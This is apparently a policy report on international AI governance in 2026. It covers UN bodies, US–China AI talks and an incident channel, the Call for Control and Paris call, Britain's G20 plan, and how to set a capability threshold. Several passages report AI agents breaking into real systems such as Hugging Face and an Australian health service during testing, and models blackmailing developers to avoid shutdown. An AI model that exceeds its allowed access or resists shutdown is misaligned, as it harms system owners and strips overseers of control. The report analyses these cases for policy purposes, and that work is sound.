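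Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticize the Dialogue more broadly in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They welcome the effort to move attention away from the usual Western governments. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they think the scale of the Dialogue's ambitions holds it back, and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Earlier forums had already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta also fault both the Dialogue and the panel's report for seldom identifying the companies and governments responsible.

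They also complain that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The Assembly had excluded military AI in its resolution, but nothing in the resolution kept surveillance off the agenda.

The UN's ties to the people who test models are also weak. The resolution gives AI institutes no formal role, and the panel may consult outside experts only informally. In September, Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. He also asked states to explore a new institution that would convene them when a model crosses a capability threshold. Without stronger ties, the UN could endorse a capability threshold but would depend on others to find out whether a model had reached it.

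Defenders can answer that the Dialogue has met only once. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López said beforehand that it should produce tangible outcomes, and the consultations of 2027 are the first real chance to do so. Aneja and Gupta don't want to abandon it either. They suggest that it separate questions that need more debate from harms that are already well documented, and base mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines on those harms. They would also have it give governments practical tools, such as procurement standards. A small country that can't force developers to publish their test results could still use such standards to refuse to buy from those that don't.

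Ten governments with testing institutes needed twenty months to finish guidance on the easiest kind of test, so the UN's 193 member states are unlikely to write a technical threshold themselves. A smaller group would probably have to draft one, which the member states could then endorse, provided the group had listened to them first.

### The human rights chief's red lines

The most specific UN statement about what should count as too dangerous came from outside the new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He described an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being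 turned off, as "AI that is too powerful".

By the first test, OpenAI's agents had met the threshold two months earlier. The test is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. But whether a model escapes depends on its environment as well as its power, so a fairly weak model might escape a badly configured environment while a stronger one stays inside a good one. More than one developer has published evaluations in which models used blackmail, so governments would have to decide whether behaviour in a staged test counts. Both signs also come late, since a regulator who waits for an escape has missed the chance to prevent it.

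Türk addressed his call to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain, a much smaller group than the UN's membership and possibly a more effective one. According to the scientific panel, a single company holds at least 80% of the world market in each of several steps of making AI chips. These companies include ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and Nvidia in the United States. The governments with authority over them could restrict supplies to a developer that ignored a red line, which the General Assembly cannot do.

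Others at the UN also want firm limits. Before the Geneva meeting, co-chairs of both the panel and the Dialogue told UN News (2026) that some form of universally accepted guardrails is needed. The panel's co-chairs can say this when speaking for themselves, although their reports must not prescribe policy.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States did not call for a vote on the resolution in 2025, but it objected when the Assembly appointed the panel. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," the American delegate said, warning that authoritarian regimes might influence them. The delegate also criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Guterres pointed to an independent review of the candidates by three UN bodies. According to Aneja and Gupta, the United States then stayed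 outside the Dialogue or on its margins.

The objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no authority. The US government may be more concerned about the panel's influence. If most governments accepted the panel's finding that company thresholds lack outside verification, they could start asking American companies to have their thresholds verified by outsiders.

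China has generally favoured the UN as the main place to discuss AI governance. Its priorities there have differed from those of the United States since 2024, when the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and China led one on capacity-building. Governments also put capacity-building first in the 2026 consultations. China has more to gain from the UN than from most of the alternatives, since it belongs to neither the OECD's partnership nor the network of AI institutes. Supporting the UN has placed few constraints on China so far, because the UN has no power to inspect a Chinese model or delay its release.

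## The US–China dialogue and China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but few of the bodies that discuss testing and thresholds include both governments. The United States belongs to the G7, the OECD's partnership and the network of AI institutes, and China belongs to none of them. China supports the UN's work on AI, while the United States distances itself from it. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and neither joined the appeals that other leaders made in autumn 2026. If only one of them accepted a threshold, the other's companies could still exceed it. Their direct talks therefore matter a good deal, though they have produced little so far.

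### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired them with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated China's account of the meeting, found "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that in August 2024 China announced a second round. But the channel did not continue after the change of administration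 in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before their new round of talks. It works as a red line and was probably easy to accept, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But neither can easily check the other's compliance, and China-US Focus expected the same problem with any parallel statements on AI.

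### The statements of September 2026

Talks resumed after President Trump visited China in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry then confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. According to Quartz, China was still deciding in July which officials to send, and it wanted technical rather than political talks.

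The talks that followed were fairly political. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade, and they also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

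| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts nearly match except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xi had not publicly commented on the new name, and his interpreters continued to use "artificial intelligence", according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

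For now this is mostly branding. Trump's September order on the new name kept the existing legal definition of AI but gave his science adviser 60 days to propose one for "super intelligence", according to *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (Goel, 2026). Researchers have used the term since the 1990s for hypothetical machines far cleverer than the best human minds. If Congress adopted that meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover no system that exists today. Even a milder change, such as limiting the term to frontier models, could leave Beijing expecting a warning about an event that American officials thought was outside the agreement.

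### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement included neither topic. China may still have agreed to discuss them, but at that point the agenda was known only from the American side.

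Exchanging test methods would be useful even without agreement on thresholds. American and Chinese testers could compare their prompts and how much text they allow a model for its reasoning. Differences in both changed the scores in the AI institutes' joint exercises. Much of this material is already public, so neither government would have to reveal secrets to begin. Exchanging tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks would be harder, because the questions themselves can be dangerous.

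Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second and final day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump can consistently reject rules from international bodies and still want a direct line to Beijing, which leaves him free to decide each case.

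### The understanding on military decisions

After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. But according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, neither government included such an agreement in a written statement after the talks.

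Bessent's two sentences differ in scope. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle in a border skirmish without human involvement would break a rule that humans take part in "any" military decision, but might be allowed under a rule about "major" operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

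Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is "involved" in every decision but leaves nearly all of them to the machine. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is much easier to reinterpret or deny because it has no agreed text.

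In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. That week, the US Commerce Department had also tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies might rent. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to wonder whether Washington wants to manage a shared risk or preserve its lead, though it could easily want both.

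### Did the November exchange take place?

The two sides set the next round for 27 November but were still working out the agenda and who would attend, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) discussed what the dialogue should cover next in the Chinese outlet Caixin. No public account of the meeting seems to have followed, so officials may have met quietly or postponed it.

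There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November Bessent said the governments were still setting it up, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

### What an incident channel needs

A channel of this kind is meant to stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that officials could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. One such incident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed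 patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, could ask what had happened, but a Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network might assume that American intelligence had sent it.

The governments first have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident requires harm, so an intrusion like the Australian one might be only a hazard if it damaged nothing and exposed no personal records. If the channel covered only harmful incidents, the governments could fail to warn each other of such an intrusion, even when a warning would prevent a misunderstanding.

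The governments could instead define an incident by unauthorized access. Each could promise to notify the other whenever an AI agent under its jurisdiction enters the other's government networks or critical infrastructure without permission. Engineers can confirm such an entry from computer logs without estimating how much harm might follow. The rule would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent that opens a badly protected web page and leaves. Officials could exclude those, but if they excluded too many cases, they would miss early signs of more serious incidents.

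Any such definition would set a threshold for notification. This threshold would be much easier to negotiate than one for capabilities, because the governments would not have to agree on how dangerous a model is or when to hold one back. But like any rule about incidents, it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

To be useful, the channel would also need a time limit of hours rather than days, and developers would need a duty to inform the federal government just as quickly. Suppose an agent in training in California breaks into the network of a Chinese port on a Monday and its developer notices on Friday. If California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents applied at all, the state might not hear about it until almost three weeks after the break-in, and it would still have to tell Washington. Chinese engineers would probably have traced the agent to an American data centre long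 before then.

Finally, each government has to name the people who will send and receive the messages. They need enough technical knowledge to explain what a model did and enough authority to reach a decision-maker at night. The collapse of the Geneva channel is a good reason to give the job to permanent offices rather than individual appointees. If the officials who run trade talks keep the job, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the messages. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

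Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and beneficial to both sides. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If an AI dialogue also closed during a political crisis, it would be of little help when people are most likely to misread an accident.

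Even with a well-staffed channel, a government could not prove that its message was true. It could order an attack and then claim that an AI agent had escaped. An honest warning might also reveal a weakness or an unreleased model's abilities. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. A first message could identify the affected network, state that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and explain how to block the agent. The other government could at least check whether the block worked.

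Abiri thinks the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring it much closer to the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. Brookings advises starting with a few narrow technical risks and leaving red lines and release restrictions until the two governments have built some trust. The order Brookings suggests seems more realistic, although models may improve faster than the governments build trust.

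### China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He argued that countries' approaches to governing AI were fragmented and that a few countries and companies might keep the technology to themselves. The organisation would promote practical cooperation, help developing countries build their own AI industries and skills, and bring national rules and standards closer together. China suggested Shanghai as its seat and invited interested countries to help work out the details. Li did not announce a list of members. Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn.

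The purpose fits what many governments have asked for at the UN, where they put capacity-building ahead of safety. The American-backed bodies mostly don't offer them this. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration had published an AI action plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so American membership was unlikely from the start.

The proposal contained no risk threshold. In an action plan issued the same day, China did call for sorting AI risks into levels, building a system for testing them and sharing information about threats. The organisation could develop these measures into a threshold, but the plan doesn't specify the criteria for assigning a system to a level.

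The organisation's progress is harder to establish. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Some of these countries may well become members, but a partnership with China is not membership, so the number doesn't show who has joined or whether the organisation has begun work.

The dates don't support the claim by Chinese state media and commentators that concern about these partnerships led Washington to ask for talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, two months before the conference. The partnerships could still affect a shared threshold, because China might persuade those countries to adopt its testing standards while the OECD's members and the network of AI institutes use others.

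## The leaders' appeals of autumn 2026 and the planned G20 compact

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that companies should slow the development of frontier models, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Over the next ten weeks, national leaders issued two appeals, and Britain set out a plan for a G20 agreement.

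### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the first appeal on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on losing control of AI. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it made three requests in about a page.

| Asked of | Request | What the signatories left open |
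|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks | Who makes the tests mandatory, who counts as qualified to run them, and which results should stop a release |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Which incidents are serious, who receives the reports and who pays |
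| UN member states | Explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold | Which capabilities count, who sets the threshold, who decides that a model has crossed it, and what the meeting can do |

The Call's request to UN members goes further than any of the four AI summit texts because it attaches an action, a meeting of states, to a threshold. In Seoul, ministers had planned to identify thresholds without deciding what should follow. A meeting is a mild response, but a government can agree to attend one far more easily than it can agree to halt a company's product. At the meeting, the government would have to take a position on a particular model.

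Such an institution would have to work quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity level. Even if states had already adopted OpenAI's threshold, diplomats could hardly have agreed on an agenda in that time. Developers would need to notify the institution as soon as their tests suggested that a model was approaching the threshold, which the signatories did not ask for.

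The leaders asked for tests before deployment, but the incidents that worried them happened before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A law requiring every frontier model to pass such an evaluation would have made the test compulsory but no safer. Rules on how developers isolate models during training and testing would address the problem more directly. A company could include such rules in its safety protocol, but the Call doesn't mention them.

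Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is also odd, because a company can commit only itself. Requiring testing of its competitors would take a law, and none of the signatories promised to pass one.

On 21 September the Finnish presidency's page listed leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. France, Britain, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea were not on the list that day. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so later counts may differ.

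The signatories include five of the ten members of the network of AI institutes (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). They also include six countries outside the OECD's partnership (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), so the Call has support beyond the West. But few companies in the signatory countries train models near the frontier, so most of the governments were asking for limits on other countries' industries.

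The leaders wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which probably helped attract countries that suspect safety rules keep the technology from them. The UN's scientific panel later gave these countries another reason not to fear limits on frontier models. In its second brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel argued that countries can also benefit from existing systems, narrower ones and openly available models that they adapt to local needs. It published the brief the day before Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November.

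If the panel is right, a country without a frontier developer would give up little by supporting a threshold. It would give up more if the threshold also stopped companies from releasing stronger open models, since the panel suggests adapting those models.

### The Paris call

The second appeal grew out of the G7. At the Évian summit in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, President Emmanuel Macron of France urged wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there that an "international forum" was needed, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The summer's incidents added urgency to this existing effort.

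On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, in person and by video, who agreed on the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* points out that the list of participants included no official EU representative, even though the EU makes many of the rules that France, Finland and the Netherlands have to apply.

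The six signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control, so the meeting added only one government to those backing an appeal. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussion but did not sign that day.

Ten companies signed too, according to a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). They were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some reports give the figure as seven, which is the number of companies whose executives attended the meeting. Four research and civil-society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero.

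The French presidency described the declaration as the first to unite company commitments behind an international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That description is generous, because 16 companies had already made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. They included Google and Meta, which BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists among the leading firms that did not sign in Paris. The main difference is that companies and governments signed separate texts in Seoul and the same text in Paris.

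### What the Paris signatories promised

Developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about their systems' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to make it easier for qualified outside experts to evaluate the systems, strengthen their own internal oversight and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation.

Other promises also involve governments. The signatories would create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, using the work of the network of AI institutes. Evaluators would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, which ministers omitted from their list in Seoul, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.

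The signatories would also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could be the most useful promise, because the G7's company reports rarely include test results. An official in Nairobi could then look up how two models did on the same hacking test.

How much officials learn from it will depend on who decides what is sensitive. A company could reasonably withhold details of a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities because they are dangerous to publish, but it could also give that reason for withholding an embarrassing score. The signatories could prevent this by requiring every developer to report at least whether a model had crossed its threshold, which would not reveal how to make a weapon.

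A company can keep the promise to be able to interrupt a model only if it controls the computers the model runs on. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs in data centres under its control. But Mistral and Black Forest Labs have released models that anyone can download, and neither company can stop a copy running on somebody else's computer. The developer of such a model can only stop it before release. The accounts of the Paris call also don't give a threshold for when a company should use its off switch.

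Governments themselves promised to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks, and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. If an agent in training in California shut down a hospital's computers in Norway, for example, the hospital would currently have to work out whether to sue the developer, the data centre's operator or the customer who set the task, and in which country's courts.

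The signatories also agreed to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a special mechanism for international cooperation. They could start the warnings without the United States. But a system that included OpenAI and Anthropic without their government would put both companies in an awkward position if American officials wanted to keep an incident secret.

The French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). The companies' record since Seoul is a reason to want both. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, and in Paris it signed new promises that had no deadline.

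### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, attended the Paris meeting, but his government signed neither appeal and wants an agreement of its own. Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

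The G20 is attractive because the United States and China both belong to it. But G20 leaders normally reach agreements by consensus, so either government could block a text that restricted its companies. Only five of the countries on the Finnish list (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) belong to the G20, although the EU does too.

On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail. He wants leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

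- People should stay in control of AI systems, with the ability to notice problems and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine.

None of the principles contains a risk threshold. The closest is the principle on independent experts, which concerns how a company manages risk rather than how much risk it may take. An assessor could find that a company follows its own policy even if that policy lets it release very dangerous models. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, interprets the British plan as an attempt to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk, which would be thresholds, but Burnham has not said what those limits would be.

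The four principles may become more precise. Burnham's team was still working on them the weekend before the hearing, according to Politico reporting summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026). Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work. An MP from Burnham's party called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

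### The institute's letter

Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. This has brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

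The institute also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Most company thresholds require extra safeguards when a model crosses them, which assumes that adequate safeguards exist. If the institute is right, a threshold for much more capable models would have to require a halt, or at least a delay until somebody had shown that the safeguards worked, but none of Burnham's four principles mentions a halt.

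One of Politico's sources said that Burnham had asked the institute to write down its most serious concerns in time for the hearing, so the letter is unlikely to be a balanced review of the evidence. But the institute's job is to test frontier models, and it still expressed uncertainty in a letter that the prime minister was about to read to Parliament.

A recent cyberattack also influenced Burnham. The week before the hearing, attackers had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and he told MPs that they had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

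If people directed these attacks, they are a different problem from the agents that escaped during the summer. A government could limit such attacks by controlling who can use models with strong hacking skills, but those controls would do little to stop an agent that breaks out of its developer's test environment before anyone outside the company has access to it.

### The promised standards

The most concrete part of the British plan is a set of proposed international technical standards. Burnham's government expects the AI Security Institute to publish them before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. By the start of December it had apparently not done so, and accounts of the plan did not mention thresholds.

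They may also be fairly modest. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, expects something short of full standards, which would take years to develop. A British proposal would add the most if it covered topics missing from the guidance issued by the network of AI institutes, such as how to test agents.

Canada is a likely partner. In October the two governments renewed an agreement on AI security, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces. They will work on standards, share information through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement calls for "interoperable" standards, which is less ambitious than the "single set" Burnham announced a few weeks earlier but more realistic, since two countries can accept each other's tests without having the same law.

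According to Politico, some people in the British government think of the plan in two stages. The first is a set of standards that AI companies would largely police themselves. The second is a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The companies might readily accept the first stage, but the experts in the OECD's survey firmly opposed leaving thresholds to them.

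The Miami summit is unlikely to settle much. The American hosts had not planned a separate session on technology, and Politico expected the war in Ukraine to dominate. British officials intended to promote the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, said that leaders' representatives usually shape the coming year's agreement at meetings in December or January and again in March. Anyone who wants a threshold in the Manchester text therefore has until about spring to get it included.

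Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late. He wants the international work to start immediately, but his government has not announced an earlier date for adopting any safeguards.

### The American objection

The US administration has not always rejected international rules altogether. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the world needed international regulatory regimes that encourage the creation of AI rather than stifle it, as PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris* reports. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

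President Trump went further in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, ten days after Bessent joined the Paris meeting.

Commercial interests probably reinforce the objection. The administration's AI plan covers national security risks, but in practice its international policy has concentrated on selling American chips, models and services abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. A threshold that delayed an American model would also delay those sales. The administration can already pressure American developers, so it may see little benefit in giving other governments a say.

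The American government does cooperate on defence rather than regulation. In his UN speech, Burnham also announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure from attack, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. Washington is also setting up the direct channel with Beijing. Both arrangements leave the American government free to decide what its own companies may build.

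### China and the proposal to slow down

China signed neither appeal. Xi Jinping supports coordinating with the United States on safety, but that does not commit China to slowing its developers down. A country trying to catch up has less reason to slow down than the leader does, because it would be accepting second place.

Amodei's proposals make the suspicion easier to understand. In a November essay, he called for risk assessments, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. He has also pushed for export controls, including a new measure to restrict China's access to chips. That measure has met opposition in the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based. He may sincerely believe both policies reduce risk, but a Chinese official who saw them together could reasonably conclude that the aim was to slow China down first and then invite it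 to negotiate.

### Going ahead without them

A senior person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government would need something close to a "coalition of the willing", the name used by the countries planning security guarantees for Ukraine. Another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The comparison is not very encouraging, since Politico notes that those countries have been working on a post-war security arrangement for nearly two years and it does not exist yet.

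Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers should try to coordinate on AI and that Britain should help lead the effort. It acknowledges that the Call for Control is only a call to action, but suggests the Call may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. It describes Britain as noticeably absent from the Call. Britain may have stayed out to avoid annoying Washington before the G20 negotiations. If so, it has gained little so far, because Trump's public position has not softened.

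Middle powers have some ways to influence developers. Several leading American companies signed the Paris call even though their government did not. Countries with large markets can refuse to buy models that no independent body has tested. The Netherlands, which signed both appeals, is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Britain has a well-funded testing institute.

All of this depends on cooperation that others can withdraw. Britain's institute needs permission to test unreleased American models, and von der Leyen said in December that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. A government that refused to buy an untested model might leave its hospitals and companies with a weaker one. A larger group of countries could take that risk more easily than a single country, which is a good practical argument for a coalition.

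The members would also have to apply the threshold to their own companies. On 2 December, Macron hosted a summit in Paris with von der Leyen, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. All four had backed at least one of the appeals. According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the AI race. Mistral and ASML announced that they would develop European computing capacity for advanced models.

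Much of what the leaders discussed, such as AI for designing aircraft, has little to do with dangerous capabilities, so the two positions are compatible for now. Nobody has had to choose between them yet because European developers are still some way behind the frontier. If Mistral caught up, France would have to make the same decision about Mistral that it wants Washington to make about OpenAI.

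King Charles III took a less formal route on 4 December, when he hosted executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which the companies had helped to write. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon took part, although none had signed in Paris. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, which probably made it easier for the three companies to attend.

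## How governments could agree, measure and act on a shared threshold

Under the Call for Control, states would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but somebody has to write that threshold first. The writers would need to link a harm that governments fear to a test result that obliges somebody to act. They would choose the harm, describe how it would come about, decide how much risk to tolerate and work out what a model must be able to do to push the risk above that level. They would then choose a test, decide how sure the testers must be, set the result that triggers action, name who decides and arrange for revisions.

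### From a harm to a capability

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance from researchers at Berkeley, covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers warn that concentrating on catastrophic misuse can distract from harms that build up slowly as people rely on AI in important areas of life. The warning is fair, but a first agreement between states probably needs a harm they all count the same way. Governments can count deaths from a biological attack, but they would argue for years about how to measure the decline of democratic norms, another harm the researchers mention.

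The next step is a risk model, which traces how an ability in an AI system could lead to the harm. To carry out a biological attack, a group has to decide to try, obtain what it needs, make a weapon and use it. An AI system might help a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that nobody can map every route to harm for a general-purpose technology, and suggests starting with a few key scenarios.

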